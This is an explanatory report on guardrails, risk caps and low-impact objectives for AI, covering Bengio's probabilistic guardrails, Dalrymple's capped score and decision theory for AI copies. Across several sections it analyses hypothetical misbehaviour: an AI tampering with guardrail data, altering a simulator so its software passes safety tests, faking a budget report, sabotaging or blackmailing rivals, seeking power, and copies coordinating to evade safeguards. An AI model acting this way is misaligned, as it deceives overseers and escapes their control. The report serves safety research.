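At larger values of α, the guardrail still overestimated the risk of most actions, but it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 50%. A designer who checked only how often the estimates were high enough would not have noticed that the errors were worst for the actions where accuracy mattered most.

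### From one action to an episode

The guardrail that knew the true probability of harm made no errors, yet the agent often died at C = 0.1. A 10% risk per action is simply too much for an agent that acts 25 times. If every pull had a 10% chance of an explosion, the risk per episode would be

1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁵ = 93%.

The actual death rate is lower because some arms that pass the guardrail are below its limit. But the agent favors arms with high rewards, which tend to be the riskiest ones the guardrail allows.

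| Limit per action | Highest risk per 25-action episode, if actions are independent |
|---|---|
| 10% | 93% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.04% | 1% |

The union bound gives a ceiling that also covers dependent actions and the chance that the guarantee fails. For an agent that takes T actions,

P(harm) ≤ T × C + δ.

With 25 actions, a limit of 0.04% per action and a 1% chance that the guarantee fails, the risk per episode is at most 2%.

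### Obstacles to a real guardrail

Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* points out that the simulated slot machine is simple enough to calculate the posterior exactly. For the real world, a neural network would have to approximate it. The network could make mistakes, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. A designer would also have to define "harm" precisely enough for the guardrail to assign it a probability.

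An agent might also tamper with the data the guardrail learns from. Suppose one theory predicts when harm happens and another predicts when someone records it. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so a guardrail with a small enough α will probably keep both. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But after a successful attempt, the data would favour the second theory.

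*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new type of AI, called "Scientist AI", that could act as a guardrail. One component would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to calculate how likely an answer is. Scientist AI would have no goals of its own, so it should have no reason to mislead people about risks.

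To check an action, a Scientist AI would consider the different ways people might reasonably interpret a safety rule. It would then estimate the probability that the action violates the rule under at least one of these interpretations, and reject the action if that probability is too high. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, because a smarter agent might find ways around it. In the short term, they would adapt existing language models for this purpose. Later, they would train a Scientist AI from scratch, so that it does not pick up human-like goals from imitating people.

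They do not claim that this would make a powerful agent completely safe, and they say technical solutions also need support from laws and international treaties. Their risk threshold still applied to individual actions or answers, and a limit on everything a system does came the following year.

### A limit on the whole deployment

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more precise design, a Predictor that answers questions with probabilities. It learns from records that separate facts from claims, so "a newspaper wrote that the bridge is safe" does not count as "the bridge is safe". Training rewards predictions for fitting the data but never for their effects on the world, which is why the paper calls the Predictor disinterested. Its answers are meant to match the honest posterior, the probabilities that follow from the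 prior and the data.

Before the system releases a prediction, its guardrail compares the probability of harm if it releases the prediction with the probability if it withholds it. The paper measures the difference in log-odds. If something has a probability p, its odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)].

A 50% probability has log-odds of 0, and a 1% probability has odds of 1 to 99 and log-odds of about −4.6. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^0.1, or about 1.105. The effect on the probability depends on the starting point:

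| Risk before | Risk after adding 0.1 to the log-odds | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.011% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 2.5 |

When risks are small, a limit of 0.1 lets a system raise the existing risk by about a tenth, so the system is allowed to add more absolute risk when the world is already more dangerous.

The 2026 paper uses two limits. The guardrail applies one to each release, and the other, called A_safe, applies to the whole trajectory, meaning everything the system releases while it is in use. For the second limit, the comparison is with a system that always abstains:

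log-odds of harm with the guarded system − log-odds of harm with constant abstention ≤ A_safe.

The guardrail limits marginal risk, which is the risk an AI's action adds compared with abstaining. Background risk can be arbitrarily high. If abstaining is also dangerous, for instance because people rely on the system in an emergency, the threshold needs a separate analysis.

Meeting the limit on each release does not guarantee meeting the limit for the whole trajectory because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, many releases could each be acceptable and still add up to a larger effect. They suggest dividing A_safe among the releases, either equally or through a running budget. If the increases added up, dividing an A_safe of 0.1 equally among 10,000 releases would allow each release to add only 0.00001. But they leave it to whoever deploys the system to show how the increases combine.

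### What the theorems bound

The 2026 paper calls a Predictor dangerous if, with its guardrail in place, it would still exceed A_safe. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a Predictor:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error, R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000.

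These numbers are made up, and nobody can calculate the real ones directly. The proof is simple algebra if C_bad is finite, so how useful the theorem is in practice depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors and training does not reward the Predictor for causing harm.

They illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

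0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

The theorem does not assume independence, and the paper presents this number only as an illustration. But the argument depends heavily on the errors not having a common cause. If one Predictor in a million failed to recognise that gradual manipulation is harmful, that one flaw could cause all 10,000 errors. The true share would then be at least one in a million. The paper does say that dangerous Predictors might be much more common if harmful errors barely affect the training error.

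A separate result needs no assumption about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the honest posterior, so the risk it adds should approach that of an ideal, honest Predictor. But someone still has to check that the ideal Predictor would stay within A_safe.

Neither result covers harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, from people who misuse the Predictor, or from agents that people build around it. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on this research, calls the last a governance problem, since no theorem about training can stop someone from making a Predictor part of an agent.

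### Twenty systems that each keep to the limit

Suppose twenty systems each add 0.1 to the log-odds of a catastrophe, and the background risk is 1%. If the increases add up, the total increase is 2, which multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The odds go from 1 ÷ 99 to 0.0746, and the risk of catastrophe is

0.0746 ÷ 1.0746 = 6.9%.

Each system alone would have raised the risk only from 1% to 1.1%.

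The increases are assumed to add up, but they may not if each system's increase is measured against a world without the other nineteen. If the systems create separate, independent risks, the total is only 3.1%. If they are dangerous mainly in combination, the total could be much higher than 6.9%.

| Number of systems | Total risk if the log-odds increases add up | Total risk if the added risks are independent |
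|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 36% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 99.6% | 11% |

The increases do add up if the systems arrive one at a time and a regulator compares the world with and without each newcomer, counting all the systems already in use. The regulator must also use the same model of the world each time. The twentieth system may then add about 0.6 percentage points, six times as much as the first, because the other nineteen have already raised the background risk. If every newcomer adds at most 0.1 percentage points, the total for twenty systems is at most 6.9%. This limit includes harm from interactions between systems, provided that the regulator's model predicts those interactions and the earlier systems don't change in other ways.

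To keep the total below 2%, the regulator could let each of the twenty systems add 0.035 percentage points, or less if it expected more systems.

These calculations ignore the 2026 paper's limits on extreme probabilities. Log-odds become infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so the paper replaces any probability below a small value ε with ε, and any above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. This could hide the early stages of a growing risk. If ε were 0.1%, a system could raise the risk of catastrophe a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, without any measured increase.

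The 2024 guarantee is easier to extend to many systems. By the union bound, n systems that each take T actions have a combined risk of at most n × (T × C + δ). But C, the limit per action, then has to be extremely small. For twenty systems that each take a million actions a year, a global cap of 1% would require a C below one in two billion, even if the guarantee never failed. A guardrail that blocked every action for which some plausible theory predicted a risk above that limit would probably block nearly everything.

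Bengio and colleagues state their 2026 guarantee for one Predictor and leave deployments with several interacting Predictors to future work. Failures in training might be independent if developers trained their Predictors separately. If each training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous Predictor, the chance that at least one of twenty was dangerous would be at most 0.2%. If all twenty were copies of one Predictor, that chance would be only 0.01%, but if one copy was dangerous, all twenty would be.

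Better training would not remove every common cause. If all the developers used the same prior and data, perfect training would give their Predictors the same probabilities. A danger that the data did not reveal would then get past all twenty guardrails. The 2026 theorems cannot rule this out, because they measure risk by the honest posterior, which may be wrong about the world.

A developer without a guardrail would also increase the risk that every guarded system is allowed to add. If its system raised the background risk from 1% to 10%, a guarded system with a limit of 0.1 could add 0.94 percentage points of risk instead of 0.10, about nine times as much, without breaking its limit.

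## An AI objective that refers to the world's total risk

A guardrail can limit the risk that one AI adds, but other systems may add risk too, so the total can still exceed the global cap. A designer might therefore try to write the global cap into the AI's objective, so that the AI considers the world's total risk when it chooses a plan.

Suppose society accepts a 1% annual risk of an AI catastrophe, but other developers' systems already create a 3% risk. A new AI has an ordinary task, such as designing medicines, and one of four instructions about risk:

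| Instruction | What the AI can do while others create 3% |
|---|---|
| Keep the world's total risk at or below 1% | Only plans that remove at least two percentage points of other people's risk |
| Add at most 0.1 points compared with a baseline | Its task, which can bring the total to 3.1% |
| Choose as if for all copies, which together may add at most 1 point | Its task, which can bring the total to 4% once all the copies are running |
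| Stay within the remaining budget that an outside authority reports | Nothing that adds risk, because the budget is zero |

The ideas behind these instructions come from AI safety research and decision theory, but nobody appears to have published a test of them against a global cap. The 1% example, its calculations and the conclusions about several developers are original to this report.

### Dalrymple's capped score

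David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed an objective of this general kind in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). In his proposal, called Safeguarded AI, a very capable AI inside a secure computing environment searches for a plan that meets a formal specification. People use the plan only if it comes with a software-checkable proof that it meets the specification with high enough probability.

Dalrymple's specification would describe the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, rather than all human values. He has compared this to protecting someone's hearing, which requires keeping sound below 80 decibels but doesn't require understanding music. If he is right, people could use such an AI to reduce the immediate danger, then take their time over the harder question of what a good future would be.

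Dalrymple acknowledges that the absence of a catastrophe is still hard to specify. One reader suggested the example of AI propaganda so effective that it makes everyone practically insane. A specification that rules this out may have to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, which seems to require many of the values he hoped to leave out. Dalrymple replied that the AI would only have to prove that its plan met the specification, not persuade anyone that the plan was good. People would settle the moral questions beforehand, with help from less capable AI. This arrangement protects the people who approve the plan, but to protect everyone else he relies on a penalty for changing the world too much, which has its own difficulties.

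The AI's score would depend on whether a catastrophe occurred, but also on the whole course of events, including the AI's own actions. If only the final state of the world counted, the AI could use any means to reach it. Dalrymple also warns that an AI rewarded for making a good outcome as likely as possible could always gain from more power, so he would cap the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%:

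score of plan a = the smaller of P(no catastrophe | a) and 98%.

Suppose one plan has a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and another has a 99.5% chance because the AI takes control of every biology laboratory. Both score 98% because the score is capped there, so the AI has no reason to take over the laboratories. Dalrymple would also give the AI a shutdown timer, because power is less useful to an AI that has little time to use it.

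A score capped at 99% would correspond to a global risk cap of 1%. But the cap removes the AI's incentive to gain power only once its score reaches 99%. If other developers create a 3% risk, the AI starts at 97% and can raise its score by gaining power over them. Dalrymple deals with other developers separately, through global limits on computing power and monitoring to enforce them. These measures might keep the remaining risk low enough for the capped score to work as he intends.

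### Keeping total risk below 1%

If the AI must keep the world's total risk at or below 1%, it can choose a plan *a* only if

P(catastrophe from any source | a) ≤ 1%.

If an AI must keep the world's total risk at or below 1% and other systems create 0.4%, it can do its task as long as it adds no more than about 0.6 points. Unlike an ordinary individual cap, this limit tightens automatically as others add risk. But when others create 3%, the AI breaks the limit even by doing nothing. The limit was meant to leave the AI free not to act, but it now requires it to intervene and remove two points of the risk others create, or more if the intervention creates risk too.

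The AI might comply by finding security flaws and helping developers fix them. It might also sabotage their systems or blackmail their staff, which would meet the limit just as well if it reduced risk by the same amount. A designer could add a rule that the AI should do nothing if no plan meets the limit. This would restrain a weak AI, which couldn't remove two points anyway. But a very capable AI would probably find a plan that did, so the rule would not restrain the AI that could do the most damage.

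In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, Alexander Turner calls an AI clingy if it stops other people from having certain effects as well as avoiding them itself. An AI that is held responsible for everyone's effects has a reason to restrain everyone. Two such AIs from rival developers could make things worse, since each would count the other's interventions as part of the risk it has to remove.

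There is still a serious argument for limiting total risk. At 3% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 26%. An AI that could safely reduce this risk but stayed out of other people's affairs would leave everyone exposed to it. Dalrymple accepts that ending the period of greatest danger will take AI with dangerous capabilities, but he wants an international agreement on what that AI should do. The parties could then decide which interventions to allow, which a 1% limit does not specify.

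Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more general reason for caution. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, and deontological if it scores the AI's actions directly, as when an AI learns to imitate people. Although a limit on total risk is not exactly a score, it is close to a consequentialist objective because it depends on the probability of an outcome, not on what the AI does to change that probability.

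Marklund and colleagues argue that a fixed consequentialist objective tends to lead to catastrophe if the AI is capable enough, because the objective never exactly matches what people want. To define catastrophe, they compare two AIs that know nothing about human preferences. One acts at random, so a humanoid robot under its control would fall over and lie there. The other is superintelligent and pursues a randomly chosen goal, for which it may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the results of these two AIs.

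Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about human preferences that the designer has to provide to stay above the threshold:

bits of information ≥ D ÷ p.

Here, p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable AI could bring about any one outcome. An outcome is an exact course of events, so p is tiny. The designer has to identify a great many acceptable outcomes, because most will turn out to be unattainable. D is how far the threshold lies above the result of pursuing a random goal.

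Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a random goal achieves 0.01 after an allowance for variation. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is not much of an obstacle. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. For an AI that maintains an electricity grid's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

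The theorem unrealistically assumes that the AI can infer nothing about how good one outcome is from how good the others are. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which the AI generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups, and they argue that the requirement would probably still be prohibitive. Both versions assume that the designer fixes the objective in advance and that the AI knows its environment well enough to find the best plan. Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting the AI's capabilities or continuing to update its objective as it works.

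The grid example does not involve risk caps or several AIs, but it shows how a limit on total risk could go wrong. The AI's score depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its software still passes. An AI that had to bring the world's risk down from 3% to 1% might similarly lower the estimate without lowering the risk, perhaps by suppressing reports of incidents. To comply properly, it would have to know how much risk every other system creates and how each developer would respond to an intervention, which no regulator knows today.

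### Adding little compared with a baseline

A designer could instead cap the AI's marginal risk:

P(catastrophe | a) − P(catastrophe | baseline) ≤ 0.1 percentage points.

The AI can usually comply regardless of what other developers do, so it has no reason to police them. It also needs to know less about them. If it believes the background risk is 2% when the true figure is 3%, its estimate of the difference may still be nearly right.

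Some limits on an AI's own conduct do not require estimating probabilities. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes "hard constraints", which rule out a few especially high-stakes behaviours. Anthropic's honesty rules likewise cover only what Claude itself sincerely asserts, and do not give Claude the goal of making the world more honest.

Researchers who study low-impact AI have worked on baselines for about a decade. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, begin with the problem that a simple goal such as filtering spam is compatible with shutting down the whole internet. They propose the objective

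U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact and μ sets how much the impact matters. To find R, the AI compares the world in which it is running with one in which nobody managed to turn it on. One version of the comparison covers billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A powerful AI could hardly make sweeping changes without disturbing some of them. Unpredictable effects would not count, for instance if the breakfast an AI made for one voter happened to swing a close election.

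The designer still has to choose μ. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI becomes useful, but they warn that the AI might go straight from useless to dangerous. A fixed limit on risk removes the need for μ and replaces the billions of facts with one question, whether a catastrophe occurs. But those facts could reveal sweeping changes before anyone knows whether the changes will end badly. A risk limit works only if the AI correctly predicts which changes will end in catastrophe.

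Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review three possible baselines and find problems with each:

| Baseline | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The world as it was when the AI started | The AI has a reason to reverse changes that other people make |
| The world if the AI had never acted | The AI has a reason to undo its own work, even if that causes harm |
| The world if the AI stopped acting now | Stopping may be dangerous, and the AI may miss delayed effects |

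Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss an AI that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. The vase would have broken without the AI, so the AI collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to restore that outcome. If the AI instead compares its plan with stopping now, it has no reason to put the vase back. But it also has no reason to undo temporary changes, for example by closing the front door after it leaves to shop. And if the AI is driving a car on a highway, stopping now would probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) that an AI gets no penalty for harm that would also have happened if it had done nothing. The car's AI could therefore cause that crash without a penalty.

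A cap on catastrophe risk limits only increases, so an AI that has prevented a catastrophe has no reason to then cause it. But the AI might use the risk it removes to justify adding risk elsewhere. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points by improving vaccines, it can add 0.6 points through a dangerous shortcut and still comply with a cap that allows a net increase of 0.1. The total risk stays within the cap if both estimates are right. If the AI overestimates the benefit of the vaccines, it allows itself to add too much risk.

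A baseline of stopping now also lets risk build up over time, because each day's added risk becomes part of the next day's baseline. AI developers' repeated small changes could build up risk in the same way. If the AI adds 0.01 points a day, it could use up the whole global cap in 100 days without breaking its limit.

A world in which the AI never acted is therefore a better baseline for a cap, but that world is hard to predict. As a comment on Turner's essay points out, if an AI did nothing, people would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another variant. If that variant would have added 0.5 points of risk, the AI could add 0.6 points and still be only 0.1 above the baseline.

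Dalrymple's penalty for changing the world uses a baseline in which no powerful AI system acts. That baseline might suit a world with one powerful AI. If a designer measured a risk cap against it when others already created a 3% risk, the AI would be over its limit before acting and would again have to remove risk that others created.

Dalrymple also notes that his penalty could give the AI a reason to control irrelevant things so that they turn out as expected. He proposes making the AI consider a wide range of possible human behaviour without assigning exact probabilities. Leaving people alone should then be the most effective way to stay close to the baseline. But his list does not define a measure of distance from the baseline, and a reader asked how he would measure it, since almost anything the AI does will have unpredictable effects on the future.

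Even with a perfect baseline, small increases in risk from many AIs can add up to more than the global cap, just as risks within individual caps can. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they call this a patch and do not claim it solves every such problem.

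They also show how to use indifference to produce a large joint effect on purpose. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each calculate one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each cares only about what happens if the other is switched off. Alice expects her coordinate to have little impact, because the laser would miss without Bob's. Bob reasons the same way, and together they deflect the asteroid. Indifference may stop AIs from deliberately combining their efforts, but it does not limit the combined effect of their outputs.

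An AI may also cause harm through people. Turner argues that if an AI is responsible for how people react to it, it has a reason to control them, and if it is not, it can get them to do harm on its behalf. He suspects that a solution might need something like the Shapley value. Naiff and Goel describe a similar loophole, in which an AI with limits on its own power creates another AI without those limits. So an AI with this kind of limit doesn't have to know the world's total risk, but it does have to predict how people and other systems will react to its plan, and what they would have done without it.

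### Choosing as if for all copies

A developer may run thousands of copies of the same AI. If each of 10,000 copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, their combined risk is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 = 0.995%.

This is almost the whole global cap. To keep the copies' combined risk within 1%, each copy has to limit its own risk to 1% divided by the number of copies.

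Copies of an AI with this objective might still exceed the cap together if each considers only the effects of its own action. Suppose each of 10,000 copies must keep the combined risk at or below 1% and believes that the others will create 0.5%. Each copy sees room for another 0.5% and uses it, so a catastrophe is practically certain.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes a decision theory that would avoid this mistake. Under causal decision theory, a standard theory, an agent picks the physical act with the best effects and takes others' actions as given. A functional decision theorist treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure, and asks which output would have the best results wherever that procedure is running. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both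 cooperate than if both defect. Because the copies use the same procedure, they will make the same choice, so a functional decision theorist cooperates.

Updateless decision theory, a closely related approach, has an agent choose the best overall policy for responding to whatever it might observe. This helps when copies have different tasks and information. They would look for a policy π such that

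P(any copy causes a catastrophe | every copy follows π) ≤ 1%.

A policy can do better than giving each copy an equal share of the risk. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 copies will face emergencies, such as epidemics, in which a risk of one in 10,000 is worth taking. If the policy allowed that risk in an emergency and none otherwise, the total risk would be at most 100 × 0.0001, or 1%. The copies could follow this policy without communicating or keeping a shared ledger.

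A developer can also tell an AI to consider its combined influence without giving it a new decision theory. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to keep in mind that it talks with many people at once, so nudging them toward its own views could affect society much more than one person doing the same.

To divide the cap, each copy needs an accurate count of all copies. If the developer expands from 10,000 copies to 50,000 without updating that count, the total risk rises to nearly 5%. Stolen copies count too, and it is unclear whether copies of last year's version do. Each copy also needs information about how the copies' failures are related. If a single shared flaw would make them all fail together, a limit of one in a million each would be far stricter than necessary.

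Developers may not want copies to think of themselves as a group. If each copy can predict what the others will do, they might get around a safeguard together without exchanging messages the developer could detect. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used a message board, which left a record.

This way of choosing does not affect unrelated systems. When one copy decides to take less risk, the others do too because they use the same procedure, but a rival's AI may use a different procedure and have no instruction about total risk. In the 1% example, the copies would keep their own risk to one percentage point while other systems continued to create three. Researchers have found similar errors in different companies' models, but sharing a blind spot won't make one model more careful when another becomes so.

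*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues that the theory becomes relevant even to agents that are only somewhat alike, such as people, if their decisions are modestly correlated and modestly transparent to others. For example, causal decision theory makes nearly every vote seem pointless because one vote rarely changes the result. A functional decision theorist can justify voting because people who reason similarly will probably vote too.

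AIs from different developers might restrain themselves for the same reason, but they would also have to agree on how to divide the cap. Suppose the cap is 1%, and developer A has 9,000 copies of its AI while developer B has 1,000. A's AIs divide the cap equally among copies and get 0.9%. B's AIs divide it equally between developers and get 0.5%. The total can reach 1.4%, even though each group believes it is taking only its fair share.

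### Obeying a reported budget

An outside authority could add up everyone's risk and tell each AI how much is left:

remaining budget = 1% − risk already committed, or zero if the result is negative.

When others create 3%, the AI gets a budget of zero. It must not add any risk, but it doesn't have to reduce anyone else's, which is the main advantage over an instruction to keep the total below 1%. The authority may also have information that no single AI has, such as how many systems each developer runs, and it can correct its figures without retraining the AI. The AI only has to know how much risk its own plan adds and whether the report is genuine and up to date.

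But two AIs that read the same remaining budget could both use all of it. If other systems have committed 0.8% and two AIs each use the remaining 0.2%, the total is 1.2%. With ten AIs, it could reach 2.8%. The purchasing agents' ledger solved this problem with reservations. Here, reservations would give each AI its own allowance, so its objective would no longer have to mention the world's total.

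The AI may also have a reason to change the report. If its best plan adds 0.5 points and its budget is 0.2, a false report that the budget is 0.5 would let it go ahead. Armstrong and Levinstein give a similar warning about an AI that estimates its own impact. If the estimate is defined as the output of "that box over there", the AI could physically modify the box. Naiff and Goel worry that an AI might change its own model of the world so that its impact appears low. They think the AI would have even more incentive to do this than to tamper with a reward signal, because changing the model would help it achieve goals in the real world.

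A digital signature could show that the report came from the authority, but not that the authority had good information or that the AI hadn't misled it. A designer could instead tell the AI to obey the budget that the authority would have reported without interference. The AI would then have to estimate that budget, and it might conclude that the authority was being too cautious. Making the AI obey the lower of the actual report and this estimate would be safer. The AI would then gain nothing by raising the report, as long as it made the estimate honestly.

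Even if nobody tampers with the report, the AI may benefit from interfering with other developers. If a rival withdraws a model that had reserved 0.3%, the remaining budget rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, which is enough for the AI's plan. The AI therefore has a reason to get the rival's model withdrawn, whether by exposing a real flaw or inventing one. A designer could exclude any budget the AI freed up, but then the AI would also gain nothing from exposing a real flaw.

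The authority may also discover that the total is higher than it thought. Suppose an AI that runs a power grid has reserved 0.1%, and a newly discovered flaw in other systems raises the committed risk from 0.8% to 3%. The remaining budget falls to zero, but people could die if the AI suddenly stopped running the grid. The authority would have to decide in advance whether existing reservations remain valid and, if not, how systems can shut down safely. If every reservation remains valid, the total will stay above the cap until someone reduces the risk, and instructing AIs to obey the budget doesn't make any of them responsible for reducing it.
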